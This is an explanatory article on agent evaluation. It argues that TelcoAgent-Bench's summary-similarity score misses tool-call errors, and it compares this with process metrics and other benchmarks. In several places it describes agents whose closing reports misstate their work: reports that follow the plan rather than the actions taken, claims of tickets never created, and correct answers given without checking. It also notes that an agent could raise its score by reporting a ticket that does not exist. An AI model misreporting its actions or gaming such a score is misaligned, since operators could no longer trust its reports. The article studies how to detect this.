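# Why Final-Answer Similarity Scores Can Hide Process Errors in Agent Evaluation

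## What is compared when an agent's resolution is scored against a gold summary?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools over several steps and then reports the result. In customer support, it might look up an order, issue a refund and tell the customer. In a mobile phone network, it might read measurements from a faulty cell, propose a new setting and file a ticket for the engineers. Somebody then has to decide whether the agent did the job properly, and payment can depend on that decision. Several companies that sell support agents charge only for successful resolutions, according to Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents*.

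One common way to score an agent's resolution is to measure how closely the resolution summary it wrote at the end resembles a reference text, called the gold summary. This is quick and often sensible, but an agent can do the wrong work and still write a summary that scores well.

### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in code and the language model carries out each step. In an agent, the model chooses a tool, receives the result, and then chooses again. The order of steps needs grading only when the model chooses it. A refund workflow coded to check eligibility before paying will always check first, but an agent with the same two tools might not.

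A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside function, with a tool name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model doesn't run the function itself. It emits a structured request, and the surrounding application runs the function (a database query, say) and sends back the output. The model then either makes another request or writes its final answer. According to the same page, a model can describe sending an email or updating a record, but only a tool can perform the action. The description reads the same whether or not the action was performed.

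The trajectory is the full record of a run, with the tool calls, their results and the agent's messages in order. Some evaluators call it a trace or a transcript.

### Three things that people call "the outcome"

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end its run by telling the user the flight is booked. The flight is booked only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide uses "outcome" to mean the state of the database, but many people use it to mean the closing message, so "the agent got the right outcome" can refer to either.

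It helps to distinguish the text an agent writes, the end state (the condition of the database, network or ticket system after the run) and the path of tool calls. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, measure these separately in a benchmark of 145 tasks that agents carry out on live Korean government data services. They score the tool calls on every task, the final answer when a task asks for something definite, and the server state when the task depends on the system's condition afterwards. They did not want to rely on tool calls alone, since a run can contain the correct call and still leave the system in the wrong state, or reach the correct result by another route.

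Scoring by end state became familiar through customer-service tests with a simulated shop and airline, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced. In one of their tasks a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money two different choices would save. The run passes if the return of that bottle is the only change to the database and if the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent may look up whatever it likes along the way. The reward is a product of two factors, each 0 or 1, one for the database and one for the messages, so failing either fails the run. (Confusingly, the database factor carries the label "action", although the program compares states.)

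Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success. In their example, an agent issues the return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database exactly as it should be. So even a careful check of the end state can still miss a process error. A check of the closing text uses less evidence, because it leaves out the end state as well.

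### The TelcoAgent-Bench task

The central telecom case comes from *TelcoAgent-Bench* (Bariah, Mefgouda and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Khalifa University, the operator AT&T and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. A network engineer states a problem in English or Arabic. The agent chooses and calls diagnostic and corrective tools, then writes a resolution summary that should give the root cause, the corrective action and the ticket.

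The agent has thirteen tools. Seven are core tools, which retrieve performance figures for a cell, plot one indicator over time, draw a coverage map, audit neighbouring cells, recommend a parameter change, simulate a configuration change and create a ticket. The other six are distractors, valid tools that none of the tasks needs, such as a lookup of subscribers' usage profiles, a traffic forecast and a record of spectrum licences. An agent that calls a distractor has usually misjudged the problem or is calling tools indiscriminately.

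Bariah and colleagues built the dataset from intents, which are types of fault. Each intent has a gold path, the reference sequence of tool calls, and three to five blueprints, which are variants with their own numerical ranges. For example, a blueprint for a drop in download speed might set the cell's use of its radio capacity between 75 and 95 percent and the speed between 4 and 15 megabits per second. The researchers sampled values within those ranges to produce the individual dialogues. Each of the 49 blueprints has 30 samples, for a total of about 1,470 dialogues, and every dialogue has a gold summary in both languages.

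The number of intents is less clear, because the paper's text gives 15, in seven categories, while its table of intents lists 20. The blueprint count fits 15 better, because at three to five blueprints per intent, 15 intents would yield 45 to 75 blueprints and 20 would yield at least 60. Perhaps five of the intents in the table were left out of the dataset, but the paper does not explain the difference.

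While generating the dialogues, Bariah and colleagues discarded any in which the tool calls departed from the reference order. Every gold summary therefore belongs to a dialogue that followed that order, and the dataset has no examples of a good resolution reached another way. At test time, the agent gets only the engineer's opening statement and must produce the tool calls and the summary from it.

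The benchmark also has no end state to inspect. The configuration tool only simulates a change, and none of the metrics checks the network or the ticket system after the run. Bariah and colleagues say they do not yet model the full loop, in which an agent reads tool outputs, makes a change and measures the network again before it reports. They score the path with separate metrics, so the benchmark covers text and path, two of the three things above.

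*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a newer telecom benchmark, compares specific answers instead of prose. The agent must identify the affected device, the object on it (an interface, for example) and the root cause, using a standard label for the cause. The benchmark matches those answers against an expert's and separately counts how many of the expert's diagnostic commands the agent ran.

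### From two summaries to one number

To compare two summaries by meaning, an evaluator first uses a sentence embedding model to turn each one into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers called a vector. The model is a neural network trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. One model in the *Quickstart* for Sentence Transformers, a widely used software library, returns 1,024 numbers for each text, however short.

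The usual measure of closeness between two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction affects the score. Suppose a model returned just two numbers per text, giving (3, 4) for the gold summary and (4, 3) for the agent's summary. The top is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A text with the vector (4, −3) would get 12 − 12 = 0 against the gold summary, which means the two vectors are at right angles. The cosine ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical directions.

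With real sentences, the scores look sensible. In Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity*, "The new movie is awesome" scores 0.89 against "The new movie is so great" and 0.05 against a sentence about a dog in a garden. "The weather is lovely today" scores 0.67 against "It's so sunny outside!", though they share hardly any words, and 0.10 against a sentence about driving to a stadium. But these contrasts are easy. Two reports on the same faulty cell have far more in common than sentences about a film and a dog, so even a poor report will score higher than an unrelated sentence does here.

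Bariah and colleagues apply this recipe to the resolution summaries and call the result Resolution Accuracy. For a blueprint *b* with *N* samples,

$$RA(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f(\tilde{s}_i),\, f(s_i)\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the gold summary for sample *i*, $\tilde{s}_i$ is the agent's summary, and *f* is the embedding model. In words, it is the mean cosine between what the agent wrote and what it should have written. They read a value near 1 as a sign that the closing explanation accurately reflects the diagnosed root cause, the corrective actions and the ticket logging.

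Resolution Accuracy is the average similarity between the summaries and their references. The name can mislead, because accuracy normally means the share of answers that are right. A reader could easily take a score of 0.85 to mean that 85 percent of the summaries were correct, but the procedure never marks a summary as right or wrong. There is also no natural pass mark, because the scores depend on *f*, which the paper describes only as a pretrained sentence embedding model. A different model could raise or lower all the scores without any change in the summaries.

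### Why evaluators like such scores

Benchmarks compare embeddings largely because doing so takes little computing time. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which made this style of comparison practical with the language model BERT, reports that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours when BERT had to read every possible pair together, nearly 50 million of them. When the Sentence-BERT model embedded each sentence once, the embedding took about 5 seconds and computing the cosines took about a hundredth of a second. A benchmark builder can likewise embed the gold summaries once and reuse the embeddings for every agent.

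Embeddings also tolerate paraphrase, unlike the older and even cheaper method of counting shared words. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, includes one such measure, ROUGE-1, which counts the single words that a response shares with the reference. Google's *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, a tutorial for the same toolkit, calls it "Fast, deterministic, free" but warns that it fails when an agent writes "Money returned" where the reference has "Refunded". In the tutorial's sample run, the agent made exactly the expected tool calls, refunded the correct $35 and told the customer so, but its reply scored only 0.56 for word overlap, partly because the reference also listed the customer's past orders. Evaluators who have seen good runs lose marks over wording have good reason to prefer embeddings.

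A second language model could judge whether the two texts agree in meaning, and ADK offers this too. Its sample configuration takes the majority verdict from five judge calls per response, which multiplies the cost. Anthropic says such judges can give different verdicts on the same material and need calibration against human graders. Cosine similarity from a fixed embedding model avoids both the repeated calls and the inconsistent verdicts.

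Similarity scores are also easier to obtain. They need only two pieces of text, so an operator could score old tickets without a working copy of the network, a ticket database or a log of tool calls. Computing a mean cosine takes little work compared with the alternatives. For their shop tasks, Yao and colleagues had to word each customer's instructions so that only one final database state was possible, and they ran every task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. Yan and colleagues used fifteen senior telecom experts to write tasks and kept 234 of 359 candidates.

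Developers can score more than the text. ADK scores the tool trajectory separately, and Google's tutorial tells developers to inspect the trace before they accept a run as a reference, in case the agent guessed the refund amount without querying the database. The tutorial calls this a "lucky hallucination".

### Four runs that end in the same words

A constructed example makes the difference concrete. It borrows one fault and its gold path from TelcoAgent-Bench; the runs and the summary are invented.

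The fault is beam misalignment. A 5G antenna concentrates its signal into narrow beams, and if one points the wrong way, people in part of the cell get poor service while the equipment appears healthy. An engineer reports weak signal on the north side of a cell. The gold path is coverage_map → recommend_param_change → create_ticket, in which the agent maps where the signal falls, recommends a new beam setting, and logs the matter. In their prose description, Bariah and colleagues also have the agent identify the misalignment after drawing the map and before making the recommendation. This step has no tool of its own because the agent has to read the misalignment off the map.

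Four agents take the case, and all finish with this summary: "Root cause: the serving beam is misaligned and leaves the north side of the cell with weak coverage. Action: recommended a beam adjustment. A ticket has been created for follow-up."

| Run | Tool calls, in order | Fault in the path |
|---|---|---|
| A | coverage_map → recommend_param_change → create_ticket | None |
| B | recommend_param_change → coverage_map → create_ticket | Recommends the change before looking at the coverage |
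| C | subscriber_insight → recommend_param_change → create_ticket | Looks at customers' usage and never at the coverage |
| D | No calls | Has no evidence, issues no recommendation and creates no ticket |

In Run B, the agent uses the right tools, but its recommendation isn't based on anything it had looked up. Bariah and colleagues use almost the same case to explain why order matters, noting that adjusting a cell's parameters before verifying coverage may lead to unnecessary changes. In Run C, the agent consults usage profiles, one of the distractors, which do not show where a beam points. In Run D, the agent guesses from the engineer's opening sentence.

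All four runs get the same Resolution Accuracy because the formula compares only the agent's summary with the gold summary, and neither text changes between runs. Checking the ticket system would show that the ticket reported in run D's summary does not exist. It would not distinguish B or C from A, since all three leave behind a recommendation and a ticket. An evaluator has to read the tool calls to tell those two from A.

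## How large was the gap between summary scores and process scores in TelcoAgent-Bench?

Bariah and colleagues ran eight small language models through TelcoAgent-Bench. In English, the models' average summary scores ranged from 0.823 to 0.886, and their main scores for the path of tool calls ranged from 0.289 to 0.644. Subtracting one score from the other says little about the size of the gap because the scales have little in common. A summary score of 0.85 is a cosine between two texts, while a path score of 0.5 means roughly "half the procedure, in the right order". How bad the gap is depends on which mistakes lower a path score to 0.5 or 0.3.

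### How the benchmark scores a path

A process metric measures the steps an agent took, including which tools it called, with what arguments, and in what order. Bariah and colleagues' process metrics all start from two lists, the gold path and the tools the agent called. Here, *m* is the number of steps in the gold path and *n* is the number of calls the agent made.

Mandatory Step Coverage (MSC) is the share of the gold path that the agent carried out in the right order:

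$$MSC = \frac{LCS}{m}$$

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that occurs in both lists in the same order, even if other steps come between them. If the gold path is *map, recommend, ticket* and the agent calls *map, forecast, ticket*, the longest common subsequence is *map, ticket*. Its length is 2, so MSC is 2/3.

An agent could get full coverage by calling everything in sight. The Extra Action Penalty (EAP) is there to discourage that:

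$$EAP = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\; n-m)}{n}$$

Despite the name, a higher value is better. An agent scores 1 if it makes no more calls than there are steps in the gold path. An agent that makes nine calls on a three-step gold path scores 1 − 6/9 = 0.333.

The Sequence Alignment Score (SAS) is the product of the two. It simplifies to

$$SAS = MSC \times EAP = \frac{LCS}{\max(m,\, n)}$$

or the number of gold steps done in order, divided by the length of whichever list is longer. In this form the trade-offs are easy to read off. An agent that completes a three-step path and adds one needless look-up gets 3/4 = 0.75. An agent that skips one of the three steps and adds nothing gets 2/3 = 0.667. The two mistakes cost nearly the same, which seems wrong for a phone network, where a needless traffic forecast wastes a few seconds and a skipped coverage check can lead to a change in the wrong setting.

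Another group of metrics concerns stability. A dependable agent should handle all 30 samples of a blueprint alike. Bariah and colleagues measure this with the Levenshtein distance, written Lev below, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. For a blueprint *b* with *N* samples, gold path $GP_b$ and agent sequences $\hat{A}^{(i)}$,

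$$GPC\text{-}0(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{A}^{(i)} = GP_b\big] \qquad GPC\text{-}1(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[Lev(\hat{A}^{(i)}, GP_b) \le 1\big]$$

GPC stands for gold-path consistency. GPC-0 is the share of runs that follow the gold path exactly, and GPC-1 is the share that come within one edit of it. Sequence dispersion (SD) compares the agent's runs with each other. With $L_{ij}$ for the Levenshtein distance between runs *i* and *j*, and $n_i$ for the number of calls in run *i*,

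$$SD(b) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{L_{ij}}{\max(n_i,\, n_j)}$$

Dispersion is the average distance between two runs, as a fraction of the longer run's length. The formula doesn't use the gold path, so an agent that takes the same wrong path 30 times gets a perfect dispersion of 0.

The Blueprint Reliability Score (BRS) is a weighted sum of GPC-0, GPC-1 and 1 − SD. Bariah and colleagues don't state the weights, but their published results fit 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively.

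### Runs A to D, scored by hand

The four invented runs on the misaligned beam, which all ended in the same summary, are a good test of these formulas. Run A followed the gold path, B recommended a change before drawing the coverage map, C looked up customers' usage instead of drawing the map, and D called no tools.

| Run | MSC | EAP | SAS | Edits from gold path | Counts toward GPC-0 | Counts toward GPC-1 |
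|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 | 2 | No | No |
| C | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | No | Yes |
| D | 0 | undefined | 0 | 3 | No | No |

(For run D, the penalty formula divides zero by zero. Any finite value gives the same SAS, because coverage is zero.)

The process metrics separate the good run from the other three, which Resolution Accuracy could not do. They distinguish less well among the bad runs. B and C have the same SAS, although the agent in B looked at the coverage too late and the agent in C never looked at it.

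The one-edit tolerance ranks runs B and C in the wrong order. Bariah and colleagues describe GPC-1 as allowing minor deviations "such as reordering" that don't affect the resolution. But swapping two neighbouring steps counts as two edits under the Levenshtein distance, because one step has to be deleted and reinserted. The Damerau–Levenshtein distance would count the swap as one. Run B therefore fails even though it only reorders steps, while run C passes because it makes a single substitution, replacing the usage look-up with the coverage map. An agent that skipped the map and went straight to recommending a change would also pass. For a cell outage, where the gold path is to retrieve the performance figures and open a ticket, an agent could pass by opening the ticket without retrieving the figures.

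Run C also shows a weakness in the Extra Action Penalty (EAP). The formula uses only the number of calls, although Bariah and colleagues present it as a test of how well an agent avoids the distractor tools. The agent in C called a distractor in place of a tool it needed, so its list of calls is no longer than the gold path and it receives no penalty. A high EAP therefore shows that a model kept its runs short, but not necessarily that it chose its tools well.

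If the four runs were the only samples of a blueprint, the average SAS would be 0.58, GPC-0 would be 0.25, GPC-1 would be 0.50, dispersion would be 0.78 and the reliability score would be about 0.32. Only one of the four runs is sound, so these scores give a rough sense of scale for the real results. In English, only two of the eight models scored above 0.58 on SAS, and only one scored clearly above 0.32 on reliability.

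### What the eight models scored

The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. They can all run on modest hardware, which is part of their appeal to an operator. The table lists them by English summary score.

| Model | RA, English | SAS, English | GPC-0, English | GPC-1, English | RA, Arabic | SAS, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.886 | 0.644 | 0.303 | 0.451 | 0.826 | 0.623 |
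| Mistral-7B | 0.876 | 0.493 | 0.048 | 0.284 | 0.817 | 0.436 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.872 | 0.499 | 0.000 | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.472 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.860 | 0.501 | 0.005 | 0.247 | 0.847 | 0.464 |
| Granite-3.1-MoE-3B | 0.855 | 0.296 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.789 | 0.334 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.849 | 0.616 | 0.067 | 0.469 | 0.828 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.848 | 0.289 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.733 | 0.300 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.823 | 0.432 | 0.048 | 0.146 | 0.806 | 0.424 |

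Qwen-7B and Qwen-3-8B are the most striking pair. Their English summary scores are almost identical, at 0.848 and 0.849, but Qwen-3-8B's SAS is more than twice as high. The pair is weaker evidence than that gap suggests, because Qwen-7B had the highest step coverage of any model (0.799, against 0.768 for Qwen-3-8B). Its SAS was low because it scored 0.367 on the Extra Action Penalty, which works out at around eight calls for a three-step path. Qwen-7B mostly did the required steps but added many unnecessary ones. This is a process error, and would be expensive in a real network, but an agent working this way might still have seen the evidence that its summary describes.

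The gap is clearer for Granite-3.1-MoE-3B, which completed only about a third of the gold steps in order (coverage of 0.340) without making many extra calls. Its summaries still scored 0.855, slightly higher than those of Qwen-3-8B, which did most of the procedure.

Failure to recognise the fault doesn't seem to explain the low path scores. Bariah and colleagues also asked each model to name the type of fault, and scored the answer by its cosine similarity to the correct label. Given a list of possible faults, Gemma-3-4B had the best English score, 0.926, but it covered just over half the gold steps (0.523) and followed the gold path exactly in only about one run in 200. Without the list, its score for naming the fault dropped to 0.682, the lowest of the eight models, so some of its apparent understanding came from the list.

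Some models' runs were stable but wrong. Llama-3-8B had the second-lowest dispersion, 0.164, after Granite-3.3-8B's 0.094, so its runs on the same blueprint were very similar, but none of them matched the gold path. Qwen-7B never came within one edit of the gold path in either language, and its reliability score of 0.147 comes entirely from credit for consistency across runs.

### Did the good summaries come from the bad runs?

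Bariah and colleagues conclude that models can write well-structured summaries even when they choose the wrong tools or the wrong order. However, their tables give one average for summaries and separate averages for paths, without pairing each summary with its own run. In principle, a model could earn a decent average summary score by writing excellent summaries on its good runs and poor ones on the rest, in which case summary scores would correctly separate good runs from bad ones.

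Llama-3-8B scored 0.000 on GPC-0 in English. With about 1,470 dialogues, even one exact match would have rounded to 0.001, so practically all of its summaries came from runs that left the gold path. Those summaries still had an average score of 0.872.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit for models that sometimes followed the gold path. Granite-3.3-8B did so in 30.3 percent of its English runs. Even if each of those runs scored 1, the maximum for a cosine, the other 69.7 percent must have averaged at least (0.886 − 0.303) / 0.697 = 0.836 to produce the overall mean of 0.886. By the same calculation, the runs that left the gold path had an average summary score of at least 0.81 for all eight models. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, runs at least two edits away from the gold path averaged about 0.85 or higher.

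High summary scores came from runs that departed from the reference, and no missing data could change that. Pairing each run's summary score with its process score would also show whether a model's summaries get worse when its runs do.

Leaving the gold path isn't always a mistake, though. Sixteen of the 20 gold paths that Bariah and colleagues list begin by retrieving the cell's performance figures, but the path for a misaligned beam doesn't. An agent that retrieved the figures anyway and then did everything right would miss GPC-0 and get an SAS of 0.75, even though many engineers would call the extra look-up good practice. Bariah and colleagues also don't mention giving the models any written procedure, so a model may have departed from the operator's preferred order because it had no way to know it. The exact-match figures therefore probably overstate how often the models went wrong. Low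 step coverage is harder to excuse, since extra look-ups don't reduce it. On that measure, Granite-3.1-MoE-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B (0.449) both missed more than half of the reference procedure or did it out of order.

### Do summary scores follow process scores at all?

Models with better paths tended to have better summary scores. Using the published averages for the eight models, the correlation between Resolution Accuracy and SAS is about 0.45 in English and 0.73 in Arabic, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

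Eight models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for the English correlation runs from about −0.37 to 0.88, so the relation could be anything from mildly negative to strongly positive. Without Granite-3.3-8B, the best model on both measures, the correlation falls to 0.21. The Arabic interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.95, and the correlation falls to 0.61 without Qwen-7B, which did badly on both measures. Several of the models are also closely related, which makes the effective sample smaller.

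Someone choosing a model may find it more useful to count the pairs of models that the two scores rank in opposite orders. Eight models make 28 pairs, and in English the model with the better summary score has the worse SAS in nine of them. Three of those nine, the pairs among Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, are near-ties on SAS, but the other six are not. In Arabic, this happens in only four of the 28 pairs.

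The summary score therefore carries some information about process, but the differences between models are small and hard to interpret. English summary scores span 0.063 from the worst model to the best, while SAS spans 0.355. The model with the third-best summary score never followed the gold path, and two models can differ by 0.001 in summary score even though one has more than double the other's SAS. Bariah and colleagues report single averages without error bars, so it is hard to say how many of these small differences in summary score would appear again in a second run.

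The summary score can also change with language when the model's tool use hardly changes. Qwen-7B's summary score fell from 0.848 in English to 0.733 in Arabic, while its SAS rose slightly, from 0.289 to 0.300. That drop of 0.115 was the largest change in summary score anywhere in the results. Qwen-7B may write worse in Arabic, or the embedding model may handle Arabic less well.

### Two missing baselines

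The published gold paths can be used to calculate how a worthless agent would score on the path metrics. A script could ignore the engineer's message and make the same three calls for every fault: retrieve the performance figures, plot an indicator, and recommend a parameter change. If the comparison looks only at tool names, as the formulas suggest, that sequence exactly matches the gold path for eight of the 20 listed faults and matches two steps out of three for another six. Averaged equally over all 20, the script's SAS would be 0.70 and its GPC-0 would be 0.40.

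Both figures are higher than those of the best model, Granite-3.3-8B, which scored 0.644 and 0.303. If the dataset contains only 15 of the 20 faults, the script would get an SAS between 0.60 and 0.82, depending on which five are absent. Even at 0.60, it would beat six of the eight models in English.

This makes the models look worse, because most of them scored lower than a routine that involves no diagnosis. It also means that good scores on TelcoAgent-Bench's process metrics are weaker evidence of a good process than bad scores are of a bad one. A model could approach an SAS of 0.7, with a perfect dispersion of 0 within each blueprint, by learning one common sequence and repeating it without working out what was wrong with the cell.

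That calculation isn't possible for the summaries without the texts and the embedding model, which is unnamed. It would help a lot to know the score of a summary written for a different fault, and of one written by a model with no tools from the engineer's opening sentence alone, as in run D. If a tool-free summary typically got 0.83, then 0.85 would be almost no evidence about the agent's work. If it got 0.50, the eight models' summaries would deserve more credit. Bariah and colleagues report neither comparison, though this would be the easiest of the study's gaps to fill.

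The test's design may also have widened the gap between summary scores and process scores, because it doesn't model agents interpreting tool outputs. When an agent on a live network calls the wrong tool, it gets the wrong information, and some of that should show up in its summary. For example, an agent that looked up usage profiles instead of a coverage map would have nothing to report about beams. If tool outputs matter little in the test, a wrong call barely affects the summary, and summary scores will stay high more easily than they would in deployment.

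### Larger models, and agents that read what their tools return

Middle East AI News' story on the release, *GSMA & Khalifa University test AI agents on real telecom tasks*, concluded that the industry should be cautious about putting current models into live networks without significant guardrails. But Bariah and colleagues' published results cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and one of these, Qwen-7B, dates from 2023. It is not known whether the frontier models of late 2026 would show the same gap on the same tasks. Newer benchmarks give some idea, though they use different tasks and scores.

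CTBench, the telecom benchmark from Yan and colleagues, comes closest to supplying what TelcoAgent-Bench lacks. Its agents type diagnostic commands and read real outputs recorded earlier from network equipment, so a wrong command returns unhelpful information. It also tests much stronger models. To compare answers with process, Yan and colleagues took only the runs whose final answer was exactly correct and counted how many of the experts' diagnostic steps the agent had carried out. The results below are for the 126 tasks that ask for the root cause of a fault.

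| Model | Correct answers | Correct, with at least one expert step missing | Expert steps covered, correct runs | Expert steps covered, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 47 | 60% | 52% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 44 | 44 | 28% | 27% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 32 | 30 | 40% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22 | 19 | 56% | 41% |

In total, 140 of the 158 correct answers came from runs that missed at least one expert check. On the benchmark's other kind of task, in which the agent reconstructs the route that traffic takes through a network, 201 of the 203 correct answers did. Some of those routes need more than 30 checks, and missing one makes a run incomplete, so the percentage of checks covered is a fairer measure. GPT-5.5 got 95 of the 108 routes exactly right while covering 56 percent of the expert steps.

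The last two columns show the same pattern as the TelcoAgent-Bench correlations. For every model and on both kinds of task, correct runs covered more of the expert steps than runs overall did, but often only slightly more. For Sonnet 5.5 on root causes, the difference is about one percentage point.

Low coverage may not mean the agent did poor work. An agent earns credit for a step only if it sends the exact expert command to the right device. Yan and colleagues removed alternative equivalent commands so that each task would have one intended route, but a strong model may still find a shortcut, and skipping a check that turned out to be unnecessary isn't obviously a fault. They also point out that coverage doesn't show whether an observation informed the answer. It would help to know how much of the reference route a human expert covers when reaching a correct answer. Still, these answers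 were exactly right, a much stricter standard than resembling a gold summary, and even they reveal little about how much checking the agent did.

Scores for the final diagnosis can also bunch together near the top. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) tests how agents troubleshoot networks when users' fault reports may be wrong. On 80 cases with accurate reports, its agents averaged 0.912, 0.942 and 0.941. The paper concludes that more cases of this kind would do little to separate one agent design from another. It also notes that when there is a real fault to find, an agent that checks the user's report reaches the same diagnosis as one that blindly trusts it.

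*TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on tasks taken from live network operations. The models scored above 90 percent at recognising what an engineer wanted and picking out the relevant details, but around 30 percent on tasks such as generating a solution. This gap between understanding a request and producing a fix supports Bariah and colleagues' broader picture, but not their specific finding about summaries.

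Results from outside telecom give the best reason to doubt that the small models' path scores carry over to current models. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and passes a run only if every applicable check succeeds, including checks on tool arguments, step order and final state. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 344 of 390 tasks, or 88 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 85 percent. No TelcoAgent-Bench result comes close to these rates. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and in what they count as a correct process. CRM-Agent-Bench enforces order where a task calls for it, while GPC-0 always requires one exact sequence. I suspect that the better models and the more forgiving rule both contribute to the higher pass rates, and running a current model on TelcoAgent-Bench would show how much each contributes.

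## Can an agent take a wrong path and still write the same summary?

The four invented runs on the misaligned beam end in the same words by design. With a real agent, a wrong call can change what it writes. But the agent may still produce the expected report, since the engineer's message and some general knowledge of mobile networks are often enough to guess what the report should contain. In that case the error doesn't affect the text, so comparing texts won't reveal it.

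### The path affects the score only through the summary

Each problem, such as one engineer's message about one cell, has a fixed gold summary. The agent's tool calls therefore affect the score only by changing what the agent writes, which is why all four runs on the misaligned beam scored the same.

A result from information theory covers runs whose summaries differ. Mutual information, written *I*, measures in bits how much one quantity tells about another, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. For one problem, let *P* stand for whether the path was sound, *S* for the agent's summary and *Z* for its score. Since the program computes *Z* from *S* and a gold summary that never changes, the data-processing inequality applies:

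$$I(P; Z) \le I(P; S)$$

Processing a text can lose information about how the text came about, but it cannot add any.

Suppose an agent takes a wrong path in half of its runs on some fault. In a fifth of those wrong runs, its summary reveals the problem, for instance by saying that it had no coverage data. In all its other runs, it writes the standard report. Knowing whether a run was sound takes one bit of information. The summary provides about 0.11 bits, and a score based on the summary can provide no more than that. Even a perfect reader could identify only the wrong runs with revealing summaries. Four in nine of the standard reports would also come from wrong runs, and the reader could not tell which ones.

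When an agent takes a wrong path but writes the same summary, an evaluator can detect the error only by reading something other than the summary, such as the tool calls or the end state. A better embedding model or a language model judge would not help if it read only the summary.

The argument holds for one problem at a time. Across many problems, summary scores can correlate with path scores simply because agents do better at both on easy faults. Across models, they can correlate because stronger models do better at both. These effects may explain part of the correlation between summary and path scores in TelcoAgent-Bench. Such a correlation would not help an operator work out which of one agent's runs on the same fault went wrong.

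### How much of a run gets into the report

Comparing only final reports can miss process errors because the reports often leave out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions with real developers. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the actions. The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct how often the agent had read files, edited them, run commands and so on. Its reconstructions scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

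An agent with only three tool calls to report could easily mention all of them, so these percentages should not be applied to telecom tickets. More importantly, the reports left out about as much when the session had gone well as when it had not, so a reader cannot treat an incomplete report as a warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

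Some reports also followed the agent's plan more closely than its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of each report's sequence of actions appeared in the plan and how much appeared in the log. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). This would be a problem in a telecom agent, because an agent that planned the standard procedure and then did something else would report the standard procedure.

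But part of that correlation may come from overlap between the two measures. A log with few kinds of action will match little of either the plan or the report, which raises both measures. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but that would not remove this effect.

### Guessing the report from the complaint

Bariah and colleagues list 20 gold paths for TelcoAgent-Bench, and 16 of them include recommending a parameter change, so an agent can usually name the right kind of action by always reporting that it recommended one. They also say the gold summaries cover ticket logging, but 11 of the 20 paths don't include creating a ticket. If the summaries for those faults mention a ticket anyway, an agent would score better by reporting a ticket that does not exist.

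Guessing the cause is harder, but the problem statement helps with that too. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to explain 911 real cloud outages from the title and a short description of each. The models had no tools or access to logs, and the researchers had deleted sentences that gave the cause away. They scored the answers with BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using embeddings. The models' most confident answers averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 on every set of incidents. The researchers checked 375 of the explanations by hand and found that 99 (26 percent) were right.

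It is hard to say how good an 80 is without knowing what two unrelated outage reports would score. But Tran and colleagues explain how a text can score well without any investigation. Root-cause accounts often take the form "A due to B", where A is what users saw and B is why it happened. The incident description already contains A. In one case, customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that spreads traffic over many servers. The model correctly reported a failure in file uploads, which was already in the description, but attributed it to a backend service, an interface or a database instead of the configuration change.

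The 99 correct explanations are more relevant to the path than the wrong ones, because each gives the true cause even though no model had checked anything. On any given run, an agent with tools could also guess correctly, make a few irrelevant calls and write an accurate but unsupported report. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes similar runs. In one, the agent correctly identified the faulty component and the root cause, a mismatch between two labels, but never checked the labels.

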